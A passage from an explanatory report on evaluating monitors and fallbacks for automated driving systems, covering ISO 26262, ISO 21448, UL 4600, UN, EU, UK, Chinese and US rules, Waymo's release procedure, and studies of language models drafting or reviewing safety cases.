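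The driving system has to stay in control during these replays. If engineers let the car follow the rejected path to its end, they will count some crashes that the system would have avoided by changing its plan a moment later. The simulated traffic also has to react realistically. Outside researchers would therefore need the method and a sample of the cases as well as the totals.

*SafetyNet* made one such comparison in simulation, running the same learned planner with and without its fallback layer. The layer reduced close calls by only 40 percent, far less than it reduced collisions, so a company that reported only collisions would give an incomplete picture. With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero however well trained the planner was. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, however, the monitor became less effective after the driving system had more training, so one checker's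 results are a poor guide to how another will perform.

Companies probably already have much of the data needed to measure their checkers' effect. Waymo says its layer checks every path, so Waymo could log every path the layer rejects. Zoox estimates the collision rate of each release partly in simulation and could run the same scenarios again with the collision checker switched off. If Zoox published the difference between the two estimates, it would be the first public figure for how much its checker changes the collision rate.

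## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

Standards and regulators generally treat a checker's results as one part of a safety case, and a company that relies on those results must also justify the checker. Standards and regulators rarely limit how often a checker may fail. The standards mostly describe how to develop a system and argue that it is safe, and the newest vehicle regulations rely more on that argument than on a fixed driving test.

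### Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its second edition dates from 2018. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could hurt them, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. These three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design, review and testing. Hazards below level A are rated QM, for quality management, meaning a company's normal development process is enough.

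A driverless taxi's failure to brake for a pedestrian would be a level D hazard because the collision could kill the pedestrian, a city taxi meets pedestrians constantly, and nobody on board can brake instead.

Nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to level D, but ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between two components. Each component must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the two components' levels must add up to the original level. Engineers can therefore divide a level D requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B.

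Suppose the requirement is that the taxi must not hit a pedestrian in its lane:

1. Engineers assign QM to the driving system and D to the monitor and its fallback. ISO 26262 recommends the higher level for the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects.
2. They show that the monitor and fallback can stop the taxi in time, whatever path the driving system proposes.
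3. They look for any single cause that could defeat both components, such as a shared power supply, clock, lidar or local model.
4. For each shared cause, they separate the components or develop the shared part to level D. If they can do neither, the division is invalid.

A rule-based monitor with its own lidar could plausibly pass these steps, at least for large obstacles. Step 2 is difficult for a learned monitor because the methods for level D software depend on reviewers tracing the code to written requirements, and nobody can write the full requirement for recognising a pedestrian.

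Dividing the requirement into B and B doesn't solve this. Both networks would have to meet level B, and engineers would have to show that two networks trained on similar recordings are sufficiently independent. If both networks came from the same foundation model, they would share a part that nobody could develop to level D.

The arithmetic of the levels can also be misleading, because a software level prescribes development methods without establishing how often the software fails. ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for random hardware faults at level D of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software and doesn't define "sufficiently independent" numerically, although even a weak correlation can make joint failures much more common.

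*Mitigating potential deviations*, University of York guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, advises developers not to assume independence and to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. It recommends different training data, network designs and development tools, and separate teams to build and test the network. It also warns that retraining can improve a network's average performance while introducing new faults.

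Their test vehicle, a modified golf cart, measured distance through two channels, a lidar and a stereo camera, but had no third measurement to settle a disagreement. The team trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a checker. Bloomfield and colleagues say that judging how well this works would require a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures are correlated.

### Hazards without a malfunction

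A network can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, along with reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the standard's terms, the network's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. The Uber crash in Tempe involved this kind of hazard, because Uber had not designed its software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk.

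ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazards less dangerous and to discover the unknown ones. A monitor can help with the first task, and a critic or a simulated adversary with the second. But a hazard that a critic misses stays unknown, and a long list of discoveries doesn't show how many hazards are left to find. The manufacturer has to set a criterion for acceptable risk and decide how much testing would show that the car meets it.

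ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, manage the quality of its training and test data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance applies equally to a learned monitor and to the driving system. It sets no maximum failure rate for a network. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard.

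ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system. It applies to Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, and to Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain. A company could use it to organise the work from the other three documents, but would still have to supply evidence about its checker.

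### Safety cases and performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, deals most directly with the safety case. Its third edition dates from 2023, and Koopman was its principal author. It lists what a safety case must consider, including the tools that produced the evidence, and requires an independent assessment of the case, but it does not include a driving test.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means the claim may be false. Suppose a company claims that its monitor approves no more than 1 percent of dangerous plans. In one month, reviewers and a critic find 500 dangerous plans in the recordings, and the monitor had approved 12 of them. That is 2.4 percent, so the company has to improve the monitor, restrict where the cars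 drive or revise the safety case, even if no car has crashed.

This indicator is only as reliable as the search for dangerous plans. If the critic and the monitor both miss the same kind of dangerous plan, those plans will be missing from both the 500 and the 12, and the indicator could stay below its threshold even though the claim is false.

The European Commission has been studying which indicators could give an early warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the Commission presented results in October 2026 from recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. Both signals are useful, but when crashes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. Indicators that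 work for human drivers may also miss mistakes that only a machine would make.

### A precedent from aviation

Aviation has a standard, ASTM F3269, written for the arrangement of driving system, monitor and fallback. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to use a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure, such as a learned flight controller. Engineers have to use established methods to assure the monitor, the recovery function (the fallback) and the switch between the two controllers.

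Bloomfield and Rushby compare using a checker on a learned component to the way engineers have long protected critical systems from commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree". They describe a spectrum of safety arguments, from those that give the learned component no credit to those that give it full credit.

ASTM F3269 is a good precedent for a rule-based monitor with simple sensors. It offers much less support for a learned monitor, because engineers have to assure the monitor too. Also, a drone can often recover by returning to open airspace or landing, but a car on a freeway may have no equally safe option.

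### What regulators require

These standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. The main legal regimes differ most in who makes the decision:

| Rules | Who judges safety | Main evidence | What an update requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | National approval authority | Safety case, with simulation, track and road tests | Thresholds still under discussion |
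| European Union | National approval authority or its technical service | Safety documents, simulation and physical tests | An extended approval if it affects approved functions |
| United Kingdom | Secretary of State for Transport | To be set out in detailed rules | The car must still pass the legal test for self-driving |
| China, from July 2027 | Government regulators | Safety case and conformity tests | Filing with the industry ministry, and new approval for major changes |
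| US federal rules | Manufacturer | No approval evidence for most cars before sale | No approval for most cars |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Manufacturer's certifications and test results | An amended permit for new operating conditions |

The rules approved at the UN in June 2026 take two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation becomes binding once a country applies it, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

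Neither form has yet changed what most companies must do. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Countries are expected to start their own process for adopting the template, but they may decide not to adopt it if they explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

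### Does simulation count under the UN rules?

The UN rules allow simulation as evidence alongside track and road tests. UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and Sidley says that authorities judge the simulation evidence and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain and describe how the car responds to failures, for example through a fallback, redundancy or diverse systems.

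A critic that grades simulated drives could reasonably count as part of such a toolchain. The manufacturer would then have to explain where the critic is unreliable, as well as show that the simulated images and movements are realistic. An authority could test the explanation by giving the critic drives with known faults.

A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This lets companies use new kinds of checker without waiting for a new test, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on whether the authority has the staff and expertise to challenge a long technical argument. In a September 2026 document, the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

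The drafters have also left several questions about AI for a second phase, which starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Proposals are due by January 2029. Japan has asked the group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end models, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the work list also includes updates and the thresholds that apply to them.

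The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would examine how a company handles data, training, testing and changes to its models. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for each model update, which would suit a company that releases software every few weeks. But a sound process can still produce a bad release. Waymo's school bus fault followed a change to its prediction software, and Waymo's monitoring detected it only after the release was carrying passengers. An authority that approved only the process would depend on the company's own checks to catch similar faults.

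### Europe and Britain

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The main regulation requires the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users, and to run a safety management system. It also sets out how to assess the credibility of simulation tools. Some vehicles could use a scheme that limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year.

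In March 2026 the EU decided to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps these cars' speed at 30 km/h. In tests, the car must stop for an object in its path that is the size of the smallest road user the system can detect, including when the object is behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can request more scenarios.

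These tests are unusually concrete because a slow car in a car park faces fewer situations than a taxi in a city. The manufacturer still specifies the size of the smallest object the system must detect. If the system could not detect a crawling child, the manufacturer could specify a larger object, and the authority would have to notice and challenge the choice.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the decision to call a car self-driving from the ordinary approval of its equipment. The Secretary of State may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how each authorised car drives, and the car must still be able to drive itself safely and legally after software changes.

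The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The detailed rules will determine how much weight simulation and automatic grading carry. Only authorised vehicles may be marketed as self-driving, according to IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche*.

### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automatic parking.

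Before launching a new model in China, a carmaker must give regulators documents that describe the system's functions, architecture and risks, and oversight continues while the vehicle is in use (Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). The evaluation methods include conformity tests and an assessment of the safety case, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the UN template but add more detailed provisions. China will therefore combine a safety case with more prescriptive requirements, which leaves companies less room to choose their own evidence.

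### The United States and California

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A company can therefore add a driving system to an otherwise compliant car without federal approval of how the system drives. NHTSA can investigate crashes and seek a recall. It also requires companies to report certain crashes, but those reports don't generally include near-misses detected by a monitor.

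NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new approach in which each exemption comes with an operational authorisation matched to what the driving system can currently do. NHTSA can change the authorisation as the system develops. It adopted this approach because fixed conditions quickly went out of date, as does a safety case for a driving system that keeps changing.

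NHTSA has also started work on performance requirements for automated driving. In the meantime, it is replacing its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The chapters may cover safety cases and advanced testing methods. This guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until at least July 2027.

In California, a company needs a DMV permit to test or deploy driverless cars, and it also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The manufacturer describes its operational design domain, summarises its tests and certifies that the car is safe to deploy. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a permit. It did so with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, both times because of what the cars had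 done on the road.

### How Waymo approves a release

Most releases don't require federal approval, so a company's own procedure is often the last formal check before new software carries passengers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, published in June 2025, outlines the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo applies them to software updates that affect safety, new areas and new vehicles.

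Together, the criteria are meant to show that the driving system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, handles known risks and is monitored for new ones. Waymo argues that no single measurement or method can establish safety. A high score from the Critic would therefore not be enough to approve a release.

Before Waymo approves a release, several levels of management, including a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board, must confirm that the remaining risk is within targets set in advance. After the release, Waymo compares the crash record with its predictions. An earlier account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says that monitoring shows whether the cars meet the measurements on which approval was based. This is close to what UL 4600 requires of a safety performance indicator.

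Setting targets in advance makes it harder for managers to lower the standard when a release is late. But *Safe to Deploy* gives no numerical targets and no error rates for the Critic or the on-board validation layer. The Steering Committee and the Safety Board are also part of the company that wants to release the software. Outsiders can see that Waymo has a sensible procedure, but they can't tell how close a particular release came to failing it.

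### Could a machine write or review the safety case?

A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages, refer to nearly 400 other documents and take engineers months to write and revise. Driving software changes far more often than air traffic control, so companies have a strong reason to automate this work. A language model could draft the argument, analyse hazards or look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

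In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that these uses work. They found 14 relevant works. Seven proposed using language models to generate arguments, six to find defeaters and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic; some covered more than one use. Only eight described a study of how well the method performed.

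Some of these studies only quizzed a model about the notation for safety arguments, and the answers were available in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found, and missed or only partly matched the rest.

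This error rate is hard to interpret. The example came from a paper published before the model's training ended, so the model may have seen the answers. A defeater that people hadn't listed could be either a real discovery or a false alarm. Such studies use small academic examples, and Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that any such ability extends to full safety arguments.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) describe a method that uses language models to look for defeaters, which are objections to a safety argument. They are concerned that an incomplete or unsound argument can give false confidence. Having a model look for objections is less risky than having it write the argument, because people can discard a poor objection, but a plausible false claim may stay in the document.

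*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi et al., 2023) reports similar evidence about hazard analysis, from using ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. It found that ChatGPT could be inadequate without human involvement, but that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. Braking for a vehicle ahead is one of the best-understood functions in a car, so a language model could find its hazards in published work. Hazards specific to a new end-to-end driving model would be a harder test.

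All these studies used models far weaker than the best ones in late 2026, so their error rates are out of date and probably too high. But Graydon and Lehman's objection still applies that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

Suppose a safety case has 50 serious gaps and human reviewers find 35 of them. If a model then examines the same document and finds six more, the total rises to 41. But if the reviewers see the model's list first and read less carefully, they might find only 24. If the model adds nine that they missed, the total is 33, two fewer than the reviewers would have found without the model. A company can guard against this by having reviewers finish before they see the model's results.

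Fluent writing makes false claims in a safety case harder to notice. Graydon and Lehman searched Google for safety cases for PES, which in this field stands for programmable electronic systems. The AI-generated summary described a safety case reasonably well but took PES to mean personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. That mistake would be obvious in a document about a car, but a false claim that the test routes represent the city's streets would look much like a true one.

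Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety case, so automating the typing may save little. They suggest testing language models against cheaper aids, such as checklists of common defeaters. Bloomfield (2025) argues in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* that people sometimes produce a good case because they had to struggle with it. But he also expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI for this work may in future have to justify not using it.

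Automation is best suited to tasks with a definite answer. Software can check that every claim has evidence, that the evidence comes from the current release and that no performance indicator has crossed its threshold. It can repeat these checks after every update, which people would find tedious. If engineers translate part of the argument into logic, a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but someone still has to decide whether the premises are true.

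### Who is responsible for approval?

The laws described here all leave the decision whether to approve a safety case with people or organisations, though a machine could recommend approval to a company or regulator. In the EU, an approval authority or its technical service assesses the car. For valet parking, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the requirements, even if another company operates the system. In Britain, the Secretary of State grants the authorisation, and in the United States, the manufacturer certifies the vehicle.

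At level D, ISO 26262 requires the safety assessor to be independent of the department that developed the system, including that department's managers and its authority to release the product. An AI reviewer could help the assessor, but a company would have trouble calling its reviewer independent if the reviewer and the driving system were built from the same foundation model.

Responsibility is less clear when a carmaker buys a driving system or checker from a supplier. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested that authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. A summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists benefits including independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, and difficulties including suppliers that withhold information and uncertainty over legal responsibility. For example, if a separately approved monitor relied on the carmaker's cameras and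 local model and missed a pedestrian, the supplier could blame the carmaker's perception, while the carmaker could point to the monitor's approval.
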